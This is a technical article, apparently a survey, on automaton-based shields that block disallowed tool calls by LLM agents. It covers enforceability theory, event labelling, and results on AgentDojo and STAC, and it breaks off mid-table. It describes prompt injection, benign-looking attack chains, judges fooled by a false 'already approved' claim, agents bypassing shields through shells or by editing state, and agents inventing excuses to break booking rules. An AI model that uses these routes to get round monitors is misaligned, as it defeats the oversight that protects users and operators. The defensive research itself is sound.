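# Finite-automaton shields for tool-using AI agents, and the problem of state explosion

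## How a finite automaton checks an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can call tools as well as write text. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that searches a mailbox, edits a file or sends money. A tool call is the model's request to run a named tool with given arguments, for example refund(order 17). A finite-automaton shield is a second, much simpler program that stands between the model and its tools. It holds a small diagram of permitted steps, tracks the agent's position in it, and lets a call reach the tool only if the diagram allows that call from the current position.

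The idea is older than language-model agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that observe only the steps of an ordinary program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor suits an agent well because it doesn't need the language model's code, and nobody can predict from that code what the model will do next.

### The agent loop

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's loop as a short algorithm. The user's request is the first observation, $o_0$. At step $i$, the model takes the latest observation, $o_{i-1}$, and whatever it retains from earlier steps, and produces an action $c_i$. If $c_i$ is a tool call, the tool runs and returns a result $o_i$, possibly an error message, which becomes the next observation. If $c_i$ is not a tool call, the loop treats the task as finished and ends. The loop also ends if it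 reaches a maximum number of steps.

A refund assistant at an online shop might have two tools, verify, which confirms that an order exists and belongs to the customer, and refund, which pays the money back. The shop's rules are that the assistant must verify an order before refunding it and may refund each order only once. Real rule books are similar. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives its refund agent eight rules, including verifying the customer's identity before acting on an order and confirming eligibility before moving any money. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a retailer's written policy into checks on tool calls, and one check blocks ten tools until the agent has authenticated the customer.

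An agent may break such rules because someone has planted an instruction in an email or web page it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. It may also break them without an attacker. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that travel-booking agents often tried to book business class after inventing an "urgent reason" for it.

The shield checks tool calls because, as Shi and colleagues point out, everything an agent does to the outside world passes through them, and each call has a name and typed arguments that ordinary code can test. The model's reasoning is free text and lacks this structure. The check also needs no access to the inside of the agent, so the same shield can guard different models. However, the shield has no control over what the agent writes to people. A refund assistant could still tell a customer that the money is on its way when the shield has just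 blocked the payment.

### What a rule about one call misses

Many guardrails at this boundary test one call at a time. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing agent rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a rule fires when the agent is about to make a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and requires the user to confirm if not. Progent's policies are lists of "allow" and "forbid" rules over tool names and arguments. One rule might allow a Slack message only when the recipient is alice. "Forbid" rules take precedence, and a call that matches no rule does not run. A language model writes the list from the user's request and can revise it as results come in, but each test depends only on the pending call and the current list.

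Shi and colleagues used such rules to cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads.

A fixed rule that tests only a call's name and arguments cannot enforce "refund each order only once." The second refund(order 17) is identical to the first, so the rule must allow both or block both. It cannot enforce "verify before refunding" either, because the refund call doesn't record whether a verification came first. *Trident* (2026) gives a similar example, in which several payments can each stay under a cap but together exceed it. In the travel example of Anand and colleagues, a flight booking breaks the manual at step 2 but complies with it at step 5, because the agent has checked the distance in between.

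Attackers can exploit this gap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) cites STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attack chains whose individual calls look benign. Their reported success rate is above 90%.

The distinction between rules on single calls and rules on histories is not always clear. Kekatos and colleagues classify both AgentSpec and Progent as languages for rules on the current call, but concede that some engines of this type keep state. *Trident* lists AgentSpec as able to use earlier calls and Progent as not. AgentSpec's own definitions support either reading. Formally, a check receives the agent's whole trajectory, but the explanation for actions mentions only the current state and the proposed action. A developer could write a Python check that searches the trajectory for an earlier refund. Each such policy would then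 be its own piece of custom code, which Kekatos and colleagues argue is hard to audit or reuse, whereas an automaton represents the history in a standard form.

### States, events and missing transitions

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is about the least machinery that can remember anything about the past. For a shield it has four parts, $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0)$:

- $Q$ is a finite set of states.
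- $\Sigma$ is a finite set of events, the symbols that the automaton reads in place of raw tool calls and results.
- $\delta$ is the transition function, which takes a state and an event and gives the next state. It is partial: for some pairs it has no value.
- $q_0$ is the start state.

"Deterministic" means that a state and an event never lead to two different next states, so the shield always has exactly one current state to store. A trace is the sequence of events in one run. To follow a whole trace, apply $\delta$ one event at a time:

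$$\delta^*(q, \epsilon) = q, \qquad \delta^*(q, e \cdot w) = \delta^*(\delta(q, e), w)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the empty trace, $e$ is the first event and $w$ is the rest. If any step has no value, neither does the whole expression. The permitted traces are those for which $\delta^*(q_0, w)$ has a value.

The standard definition, given by Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025) in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, differs from the shield's version in two ways. Its transition function has a value for every pair of state and symbol, and it has a fifth part, a set of final or "accepting" states that mark a trace as satisfying the specification. The shield's version can be converted by treating all its states as accepting and adding one new state that receives every missing transition and leads only to itself. Mezini and colleagues call this a failing state, since no accepting state is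 reachable from it and a trace that enters it has permanently broken the rule. A shield is meant to keep the agent out of that state, so its diagram can omit it. *Trident*, whose policies are also automata over tool calls, uses accepting states only to mark a finished task, and it permits any trace that has followed the policy so far, even if the task is unfinished.

Let $q$ be the current state and $e$ the event for the proposed call. If $\delta(q, e)$ is defined, the shield runs the call and moves to state $\delta(q, e)$. Otherwise, it blocks the call, stays in $q$, and returns an error message to the model.

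A missing transition means "block" because whoever draws the diagram will forget something. If the default were "allow", a forgotten case would let through a harmful call, such as a double refund, which may go unnoticed in the accounts for months. When the default is "block", a forgotten case stops a legitimate call instead. This false block is a nuisance, but somebody will usually notice it and complain.

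The state represents what has happened so far, and a blocked call has not happened, so it need not change the state. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a monitor as a start state, a function that allows or denies each request, and a function that updates the state after other steps. In the paper's worked example, the monitor tracks which tools the agent may use, and a denial returns the same state as before. The general definition would also permit a monitor that counts denials and shuts out an agent that collects too many. For refunds, leaving the state unchanged is right. If a blocked refund moved the automaton to "refunded", an assistant that tried too early and then verified the order properly could never pay the customer.

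### One order, three states

The automaton for order 17 has the states unverified, verified and refunded, and starts in unverified. Its events are verify and refund.

| Current state | verify | refund |
|---|---|---|
| unverified | run, go to verified | block, stay in unverified |
| verified | run, stay in verified | run, go to refunded |
| refunded | run, stay in refunded | block, stay in refunded |

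Four of the six pairs of state and call have a next state, and the other two are blocked. The assistant can call verify in any state, since checking an order twice does no harm, but only the first call changes the state. In the bottom row, verify leaves the state at refunded. If it led back to verified, the assistant could refund the same order repeatedly by calling verify before each refund.

The entry at the top left is just as easy to get wrong. The first draft of the authentication rule in *NOMOS* blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two tools used for authentication. An automatic check for rules that block themselves caught the mistake.

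In a permitted run, the assistant first proposes verify while the automaton is in the unverified state. The table has an entry for that call in that state, so the tool runs and the state becomes verified. The assistant then proposes refund, the tool pays out and the state becomes refunded. If the assistant verifies the order again to write its closing message, the call runs and the state remains refunded.

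Here is a run with an impatient assistant:

| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | unverified | block | unverified |
| verify | unverified | run | verified |
| refund | verified | run | refunded |
| refund | refunded | block | refunded |

The assistant proposed four calls, and only verify and refund ran, in that order. Whatever sequence of calls the assistant proposes, the trace of calls that have run is always permitted, because the empty trace is permitted and the shield adds an event only when a transition exists for it. This property is known as soundness. For order 17, a permitted trace is either any number of verifies, including none, or at least one verify followed by a single refund and then any number of verifies.

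For simplicity, the table treats any verify call that ran as successful. A real labeller, the code or model that turns raw calls and results into events, would have to read the tool's result first. The automaton also covers only one order, and the number of states starts to multiply when it has to track the progress of many orders at once.

### Blocking and reporting

A monitor could run the same automaton but only report violations, without blocking the call. Kekatos and colleagues studied this kind of reporting by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor that used logical formulas instead of an automaton. Their five general rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came only at that call. In that second group, a shield that checks each call before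 running it could still block the harmful one, but a monitor that reports a call after it has run would be too late.

The same rules also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. These false alarms waste a reviewer's time when a monitor only reports them, but a shield would have stopped legitimate work. The replay doesn't show how much work, because nobody re-ran the agents to see what they would do after a block.

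Monitors can block an action in several ways. Schneider's monitors terminate the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* distinguishes them from monitors that suppress one action and let the program continue, as the refund shield does. AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, run a substitute action or make the model re-examine its plan. Progent by default returns an error message with a reason, so that the agent can try something else. Anand and colleagues also tell the agent which step it missed. After a premature train booking, the agent receives the rule it broke and the distance check it should make first.

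### Two assumptions

These checks offer little protection unless every tool call passes through the shield and the agent cannot change the shield. The automaton can't ensure either condition by itself, so the system around it has to.

Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation. Dongol assumes that a deployed model reaches its tools only through the monitor, which decides one request at a time. AgentDojo's test harness meets this condition because the same code checks each call before executing it. An agent with an unmonitored browser violates it, as would a refund assistant that also had a command line and the payment provider's password. The assistant could send the money from the command line without making a refund call, and the automaton would stay in the "verified" state.

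Some agents issue calls in parallel, so the shield has to put simultaneous calls in some order and finish with one before it looks up the next. If two copies of refund(order 17) arrived together and the shield looked up both before updating its state, it would find the state "verified" each time and allow both refunds. *Trident* adds that a call's arguments must stay fixed between the check and the execution. Otherwise the shield could approve a refund for order 17 and the tool could pay out on order 18.

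The second condition covers the shield's code, its diagram and its stored state. An agent that can write to the state file could set the state back to verified. Policies that change during a task create a less obvious weakness. In Progent, a solver detects any revision that would permit more calls than before, and such a revision needs approval, so the protection depends on the approver's judgment. *Trident* tested Progent on a task in which a supplier's offer carried a false account number, and approved every revision automatically. The agent paid the attacker in two of three runs, after a policy update. Three runs of one task in a competitor's paper are weak evidence, and Progent reached its 1.0% on AgentDojo with the same approve-everything setting. Still, the failure is easy to understand, because the attacker's text had influenced the rules meant to stop the attacker. The refund automaton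 prevents this by keeping its diagram fixed for the whole run, so that only the current state changes.

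## Which rules an automaton can enforce

The refund automaton covers two rules about one order. A shop may want other rules, such as requiring a confirmation email after every refund, or allowing refunds only to the account that made the payment. A shield that must decide on each call as it arrives can't guarantee that the email will be sent, however much memory it has. A shield can check the account, but a finite automaton isn't enough if the number of accounts is unlimited.

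### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A policy $P$ is a set of permitted traces, which may be finite or, for a program that never stops, infinite. A finite trace $u$ is a bad prefix if neither $u$ itself nor any continuation of it lies in $P$. After a bad prefix, nothing the agent does can repair the run. Every other finite trace is a good prefix. A policy is a safety property if every forbidden trace $x$ begins with a bad prefix:

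$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

Here $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ events of $x$, and $y$ is any continuation, including the empty one.

Both refund rules are safety properties. The trace "refund" is a bad prefix for "verify before refunding", because a later verification can't change the order of events. The trace "verify, refund, refund" is a bad prefix for "refund only once". The confirmation rule has no bad prefixes, because an assistant that has paid a refund can still send the email, however many other calls it has made since. This makes the rule a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace has some permitted continuation.

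Suppose the shop adds a deadline requiring the email to be sent within ten calls of the refund. Whether this is a safety property depends on how the policy treats a run that stops before the deadline without sending the email. Schneider counts a limit on waiting as a safety property because no later step can undo a missed deadline. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), an extended version of *More Enforceable Security Policies*, classes a similar limit as a mixture of safety and liveness. Under its definition, a run that stops after eight steps without completing the required action already violates the policy, even though a ninth step could have made it comply.

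### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if its output always obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a shield could prevent every double refund by blocking every call.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts both requirements to tool-using agents. Ray's "gate" is a shield that allows, blocks or replaces each call before it runs. The agent proposes a sequence of calls, and the calls that run form the committed trace. The exact conditions are then:

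- A gate is sound for $P$ if the committed trace lies in $P$, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is transparent for $P$ if, whenever the proposed trace lies in $P$, the committed trace matches it after every single step.

Ray's wording of soundness is slightly weaker, requiring only that the committed trace contain no bad prefix. The two versions are equivalent for safety properties but not for the confirmation rule. That rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound under Ray's wording. Ray's main theorem requires the stronger version.

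The refund shield meets both conditions. It is sound because of how it adds events to the trace. It is transparent because every prefix of a permitted trace is also permitted, so the diagram has a transition for each call in that trace.

Transparency is relative to the policy as written. If a gap in the diagram makes the shield block a legitimate call, the shield doesn't violate transparency, because the written policy forbids that call. Ray's gates, like the refund shield, decide only from the calls that have run, so a monitor that counts denials is not a gate in Ray's sense.

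### Why stopping a run enforces only safety properties

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider derives the limits of monitors that can only terminate a program from three facts about them.

Such a monitor observes only one run, so the policy must be a condition that each run meets or fails by itself. Some security policies aren't, such as a rule that the refund assistant's emails must not reveal whether a customer is on a list of suspected fraudsters. Judging an email would require comparing it with the one the assistant would have written if the same customer were not on the list, and no single run contains both.

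The monitor also cannot base its decisions on future steps. Some traces would violate the policy if the run stopped now, but could still be repaired by a later step. Because the program might stop at any moment, the monitor has to reject such a trace immediately, which prevents the repair. An enforceable policy therefore cannot permit any continuation of a forbidden finite trace.

A monitor that rejects a run must do so after finitely many steps. The rules it can enforce are therefore safety properties, meaning that every forbidden run has a finite beginning with no permitted continuation.

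The converse is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone has to wait for a resource. Exceeding the limit can't be undone, but terminating the program doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. A shop's promise to pay refunds within 14 days has the same problem, and blocking the assistant would only delay the refund. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds, termination works, since a terminated program takes no more steps.

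Clocks are one example of something a shield can't control. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a safeguard can suppress events that the system controls, but not the actions of users or the environment. In the paper's example, an agent checks a passport application and records that the draft is ready, and then the applicant, Oma, edits a required field. A shield can't prevent the edit, so it can't enforce "nobody edits a checked draft". It can enforce "never submit a draft that has changed since its last check", because every shortest violation of that rule ends with the agent's own submission, which the shield can block.

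A policy that fails these tests may have a stricter version that passes them. If the original policy permits every trace that the stricter one does, a monitor that is sound for the stricter policy is also sound for the original. Schneider points out that monitors handle secret information this way. One two-state automaton in the paper forbids all messages after the program has read a file. This prevents the program from leaking the file's contents by message, but it also blocks unrelated messages. Under such a rule, a refund assistant that looked at the fraud list could send no more emails for the rest of the run.

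### Holding actions back

The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues can insert actions as well as suppress them, and by combining the two they can hold an action back and release it later.

The paper's example is a market where a customer must pay for every apple taken. When the customer tries to take $n$ apples, the automaton suppresses the action take($n$). If pay($n$) comes next, it emits take($n$) and pay($n$) together. If anything else comes next, it issues a warning and does not emit take($n$). The automaton can also suppress a payment that comes first and hold it while the customer browses.

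With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite traces, including ones that are not safety properties. It suppresses actions until the whole trace so far obeys the policy, then emits the suppressed actions. It therefore leaves a compliant run unchanged and cuts any other run down to its longest compliant prefix.

All this takes memory. In a construction from *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), each state of the automaton is a pair of sequences, the actions already released and the actions still held, so there are infinitely many states. The market automaton also needs infinitely many states, because it must record how many apples are in the transaction. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper on the computers that run industrial machinery, cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some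 of the properties that finite automata can recognise.

The power of edit automata also depends on being allowed to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next, edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties, provided the program may attempt its actions in any order. If a policy forbids a trace but permits a continuation of it, the automaton has to change the forbidden trace. When the continuation arrives, the automaton's output already differs from the permitted trace.

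They recommend this stricter standard for interactive programs, where an action must return a value before the program can go on. A tool-using agent is such a program. If the shield holds a refund back until the assistant sends the confirmation email, the shield has no payment result to return. It could return a message that the refund is pending, but the assistant would then be working from a different result than it would have received without the shield.

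A shield can undo a file edit if it has kept a copy, but it can't let a refund through and undo it when no email follows if the money has already gone to an outside account. Ray attributes the loss of the edit automaton's power to irreversibility alone. This explanation is slightly incomplete, because a shop can delay a payment it hasn't yet sent. The power is lost because the payment can't be taken back and the gate also can't delay the call. The gate must allow, block or replace each call immediately, and transparency requires it to allow every call of a compliant run.

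### The theorem for agent gates

Ray's Theorem 1 describes exactly what such a gate can enforce. The gates in it are register automata, which are finite automata with some extra memory for data such as account numbers and running totals. They may also consult a fixed list of yes-or-no facts about each call, and the theorem assumes that those answers are correct; Ray treats judges that make mistakes separately. The theorem is that a deterministic gate of this kind can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if

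1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. an automaton of the same kind, with access to the same facts, recognises its good prefixes.

The policy must also permit at least one trace, because otherwise the gate would have failed before the first call. The same proof works for plain finite automata if one leaves out the extra memory throughout.

The "if" direction uses the refund shield's construction, with the automaton for good prefixes as its diagram. Every prefix of the committed trace is then good, so the trace lies in $P$ because $P$ is a safety property. If the agent's proposals form a permitted trace, all prefixes of that trace are good, so the gate blocks none of the proposals.

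For the "only if" direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace $x = x_1 x_2 \dots$ has no bad prefix, so for each $t$ there is a permitted trace $z^{(t)}$ that agrees with $x$ on the first $t$ events. Suppose the agent proposes the calls of $x$ in order and the gate has allowed $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$. The gate is deterministic, and its decision on $x_t$ depends only on those calls and on $x_t$. If the agent were following $z^{(t)}$, the gate would receive the same calls, and transparency would require it to allow $x_t$. It therefore allows $x_t$ here too. By induction, the gate allows all of $x$, which is forbidden, and this contradicts soundness.

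We still need an automaton that recognizes the good prefixes, and the gate can serve as one. We run it on a finite trace and reject the trace as soon as the gate does anything other than allow a call. A good prefix has a permitted continuation, so transparency makes the gate allow every call in it. In a bad prefix, the gate must refuse the call that first makes the trace bad, if it hasn't already refused an earlier one. Otherwise the agent could stop after that call and leave a forbidden trace.

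The argument still holds if the gate can replace calls with safer ones, or if it randomises its decisions but must be sound and transparent with probability one. At every step, the forbidden trace $x$ looks just like the start of a permitted trace, so a transparent gate can never replace a call in it. Replacement may still be useful in other cases, because a safe substitute can help the agent more than an error message.

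Ray's Proposition 1 applies this to the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate blocks the agent's first payment, it interferes with the compliant run "pay, confirm". If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the payment has already gone through. An edit automaton enforces the policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Since edit automata can also enforce everything that a gate can, gates are strictly weaker.

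A shop that wants a confirmation email for every refund therefore has to change the rule or the tools. It could require the email before the refund, which is a safety property, but some customers would then get emails about refunds that never arrive. It could also forbid every call except the email after a refund. Schneider gives a similar automaton for a seller who, after taking a customer's money, may do nothing except deliver. Schneider notes that this doesn't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop.

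It is probably better to have the refund tool send the email itself. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties when the program is known to produce only certain traces. In their example, a preprocessing step inserts a "close" command at every exit of a program, so the monitor can safely allow an open file. A language model's next call can't be guaranteed in this way, but the behavior of ordinary code inside a tool can.

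### How much a finite automaton can remember

Ray also considers gates that run an arbitrary program instead of an automaton. These too can enforce only safety properties, so more memory would not make the confirmation rule enforceable. But memory greatly affects which safety properties a gate can enforce, and a finite automaton's only record of the past is its current state.

Schneider allowed monitors to have infinitely many states because some safety properties need them. One example is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, since that sum can grow without bound. Schneider expected finite storage to be enough in practice because the policies of real systems seem to need only modest amounts. That is plausible for a computer's storage, but much less plausible for a diagram that needs a separate state for each possible content of the memory.

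The Myhill–Nerode theorem (1957) gives the exact number of states that a rule requires. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either permitted after both or forbidden after both, and the smallest automaton for a rule has one state for each class of equivalent histories. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton can enforce the rule.

A diagram must lead non-equivalent histories to different states. If two such histories led to the same state, the diagram would treat any continuation the same way after both. But some continuation is permitted after one history and forbidden after the other, so the diagram would be wrong in one case. One state per class is also enough. Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same event follows both, so each state has a single next state for each event, as a DFA requires.

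For a safety property, all bad prefixes fall into one class, because none of them has a permitted continuation. This class is the failing state that a shield's diagram leaves out, so a shield needs one state for each class of good prefixes. The rules for order 17 produce three such classes, so a correct shield for them can't have only two states. A refund is permitted after "verify" but not after the empty history or after "verify, refund". Those last two histories belong to different classes because the continuation "verify, refund" is permitted after the empty history but forbidden after a refund.

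The same method sorts other rules:

| Rule | What the state has to record | States in the smallest shield |
|---|---|---|
| Verify an order before refunding it | whether a verification has happened | 2 |
| Verify an order first and refund it only once | unverified, verified or refunded | 3 |
| Send at most three emails | how many emails have gone out | 4 |
| Refund an order only to the account that paid, with $n$ possible accounts | which account paid, if any | $n + 1$ |
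| The same rule with unlimited accounts | which account paid, if any | infinitely many |
| Never accept more returns than loans, with no upper limit | how many loans are outstanding | infinitely many |

The email rule needs four states because the agent can have sent zero, one, two or three emails. For example, an agent that has sent one email may send two more, but an agent that has sent two may send only one more, so those histories can't share a state. A limit of $k$ emails requires $k + 1$ states.

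In the account rule, suppose the customer pays once, from a single account. After a payment from account A, the rule permits a refund to A, but after a payment from account B it does not. Payments from different accounts therefore give histories that aren't equivalent, so the diagram needs at least one state per account. (The theorem is usually stated for a finite set of events, and unlimited accounts would make that set infinite, but the argument about shared states doesn't depend on this assumption.) Real account numbers have a fixed length, so there are finitely many, but with ten digits there could be ten billion of them. This makes the rule impractical for a diagram alone, but a shield can enforce it easily with one added memory cell that stores the payer's account number. Ray's register automata have such cells.

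Suppose the loans rule applies to a library's assistant. If the rule is that returns must equal loans at the end of the run, it isn't a safety property, because further returns can always make up the difference. A shield could enforce the part of the rule that says returns never outnumber loans. It would have to count outstanding loans, since five returns are permitted after five loans but not after four. Each possible number of outstanding loans therefore needs its own state, and one cell for an account number wouldn't help. If the library lets at most 20 books out at a time, 21 states are enough.

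The rule "refund each order only once" requires infinitely many states if order numbers are unlimited, because the state has to record which orders the assistant has already refunded. If the set of orders is fixed, the diagram is finite, but its size grows exponentially with the number of orders.

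## Turning tool calls and results into events

Soundness and transparency are properties of event traces, but an agent produces raw calls such as refund(order 17, $40), and its tools reply with data or free text. The labeller has to translate these calls and replies into the few symbols in the automaton's alphabet. If it picks the wrong symbol, the shop can pay a refund it shouldn't, even if the automaton makes every transition correctly.

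Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define the labeller as a function

$$L : (I \times O)^+ \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

Here $I$ is the set of inputs a model can receive, $O$ is the set of outputs it can produce, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a finite list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the customer has paid". The function takes the history so far and returns the set of facts that hold at that point. A DFA can treat each such set as one event.

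Labelling discards information, which is harmless only if the policy doesn't depend on it. If a policy permits one raw history and forbids another that produces the same events, the shield has to allow both or block both. For example, if the labeller turns refund(order 17) and refund(order 18) into the same event, a shield that stops a second refund of order 17 will also stop the first refund of order 18.

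### Exact, recorded and semantic labels

Some labels follow exactly from the call, such as the tool's name, the order number and whether the amount exceeds $100. A few lines of ordinary code can extract them. That code can have bugs, but persuasive wording in the call won't change the labels it produces.

Other labels depend on records outside the call. To find out who owns order 17, the labeller has to query the shop's database, so an error there can make the label wrong. The agent shouldn't supply this fact, because it may have taken it from a customer's email. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) follows this principle in its incident-response agent. The language model chooses an action and may attach a note, but the monitor never receives the note, and the facts that determine whether an action is safe come from elsewhere. To enforce a daily spending cap, Ray likewise has a trusted clock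 attach the date to each transfer.

Semantic labels depend on what a text means. For example, a person or a model has to judge whether an email contains personal data, because no database field records it, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong. The automaton processes a wrong label the same way as a correct one.

### How a correct automaton permits a forbidden refund

Suppose order 17 belongs to someone else, and the labeller emits the event verify whenever the verify tool runs, without reading the result.

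| What happens | Event | State after |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls verify(order 17), and the tool replies that the order belongs to another customer | verify | verified |
| The assistant calls refund(order 17), and the money goes out | refund | refunded |

The automaton correctly accepted the trace "verify, refund", but the labeller should have emitted verify only after the check succeeded. A failed check needs its own event, which leaves the automaton's state unchanged.

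Whether a false event or a missed one is worse depends on the event. If the labeller reports a verification that never happened, the shop can lose money, whereas missing a real verification only causes a false block. For refunds, missing the event is more dangerous because it allows a second payment. So if the payment provider times out and nobody knows whether the money has moved, the labeller should report a refund, even though this may block a legitimate retry.

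Kekatos and colleagues documented a dangerous labelling error in their own work. Their labeller treated a call as an approval if the tool's name contained certain strings, including "ack", which was meant to match tools for acknowledging something. Because "slack" also contains "ack", the labeller counted 595 calls that invited or removed users as approvals in the tasks set in the chat program Slack. Each of these calls disabled every rule for the rest of its run. Correcting the approval patterns raised the share of successful attacks detected on those tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

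### Labels that are too coarse

An accurate label can still cover calls that the monitor should treat differently. In an example from Dongol, Alice must approve every message her agent sends. She reads a draft reply and approves it, but the monitor records only that she has approved one use of the send tool. An instruction hidden in an email then makes the agent send her private data. The monitor allows this call, which uses up the approval, and then blocks the reply Alice wanted.

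Dongol's remedy is to approve the exact text, so the injected message goes out only if it is identical to Alice's reply. A small leak remains, since an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data equals the reply.

A shell, which runs whatever commands the agent types, is the extreme case. One call can run a script that verifies order 17, refunds it and refunds it again. Even if that call passes through the shield, the automaton receives only one event, so it can't check the sequence of steps. The keyword labels that Kekatos and colleagues use have this weakness. Any tool with "terminal" in its name is labeled as one that operates or configures a device, regardless of the command, so listing a folder and wiping a disk get the same label.

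A labeller can parse simple commands, but a script can contain loops and variables or run a file that the agent has just written, and no program can predict in general what another program will do. The shop could block the shell or have a person approve each command, but it is usually better to replace the shell with narrow tools, such as verify and refund, whose names and arguments show what they do. The shop could also monitor the script's individual operations, but the events would then be opened files and network connections, and a connection to the payment provider doesn't show which order the payment is for.

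### How well models judge meaning

For semantic labels, Alamdari and colleagues propose using a language model only to label events and a formal monitor to track their order. They found that when models read a whole transcript and judge whether the agent broke a rule, they become less accurate as the relevant events get further apart and as the number of rules and facts grows. With a monitor, even small models matched or beat frontier models that judged the transcript without one. TemporalGuard, described in the survey *SoK* (2026), also turns messages into yes-or-no facts and checks their order with temporal logic.

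The labels can still be wrong. Ray had 23 judges, a mix of general language models and dedicated safety classifiers, score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo for the risk of breaking a policy. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray measured the judges by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better.

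A gate turns scores into decisions by blocking whatever scores at or above a threshold. Ray chose the threshold from known violations, aiming to miss no more than a fraction $\delta$ of them. With $n$ violations, the threshold is the $\lfloor (n+1)\delta \rfloor$-th lowest of their scores. At $\delta = 0.05$, all 23 judges had to block everything because the sample was too small. Only half of the 35 violations were available for choosing the threshold, so $(n+1)\delta$ was below 1 and there was no such score to take. At $\delta = 0.10$, a judge built on the model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations, but it also blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

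These judges had only the text of an instruction, not the history that led to it, and an agent's real calls may be easier or harder to judge. Eight of the 11 judges tested also missed more violations when Ray appended a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, with the share missed rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. That claim would not affect a spending cap, which depends on the amount.

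Ray then placed two judges in front of a live 7-billion-parameter agent while it faced prompt injections in AgentDojo. Each row below covers 949 episodes.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The loss was clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate blocked 85% of calls there, and completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate reduced completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks across the task groups wasn't statistically significant. The two gates used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that the smaller model is better at deciding which calls to block.

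Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In a separate set of 389 paired episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it. In those five, a blocked call led the agent to take different steps, during which another attack worked. A judge's score on a fixed list of items can't predict such effects. Ray therefore recommends using an automaton for whatever code can check exactly, and a judge only for the rest.

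### What recorded attacks can test

Kekatos and colleagues used no judges. Their labeller sorts calls into classes by keywords in the tool's name, and MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, checks the resulting events. All five of their rules have the same form. For destructive actions, the rule is

$$\Box\,\forall a.\,(\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{approved}(a))$$

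which means that at every point ($\Box$), a destructive action requires an approval at some earlier time ($\blacklozenge$). The other four rules cover switching off a protection, committing money, sending information out, and operating or configuring a device.

The evaluation replayed 6,680 attacked and 123 harmless runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, along with STAC's attack chains. On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 chains, or 71.8%. Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same number, so a fault in the temporal reasoning is unlikely to explain the misses. Many of the missed chains ended in actions that none of the five classes covered, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

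On AgentDojo, the rules falsely flagged 36 of the 123 harmless runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. Banking had the highest false-alarm rate. The rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks there, but also flagged 19 of 24 harmless runs, because making payments is a normal part of a banking assistant's job.

AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, which would normally separate a legitimate payment from a suspicious one, because the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone. Without approvals, each rule reduces to flagging every call of a risky type, and as Kekatos and colleagues point out, a keyword filter with no memory would have given the same verdicts. The 70.1% detection rate on AgentDojo is therefore not evidence that tracking the history helps.

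Better labels didn't solve this problem. The researchers classified 54 tools by hand, and the keyword labels matched theirs for 47. Using the handmade labels raised the detection rate to 79.9%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 43.9%, because the rules now caught more of the risky calls in harmless runs too.

The recordings leave out much of what a rule about history needs:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | A rule that needs it |
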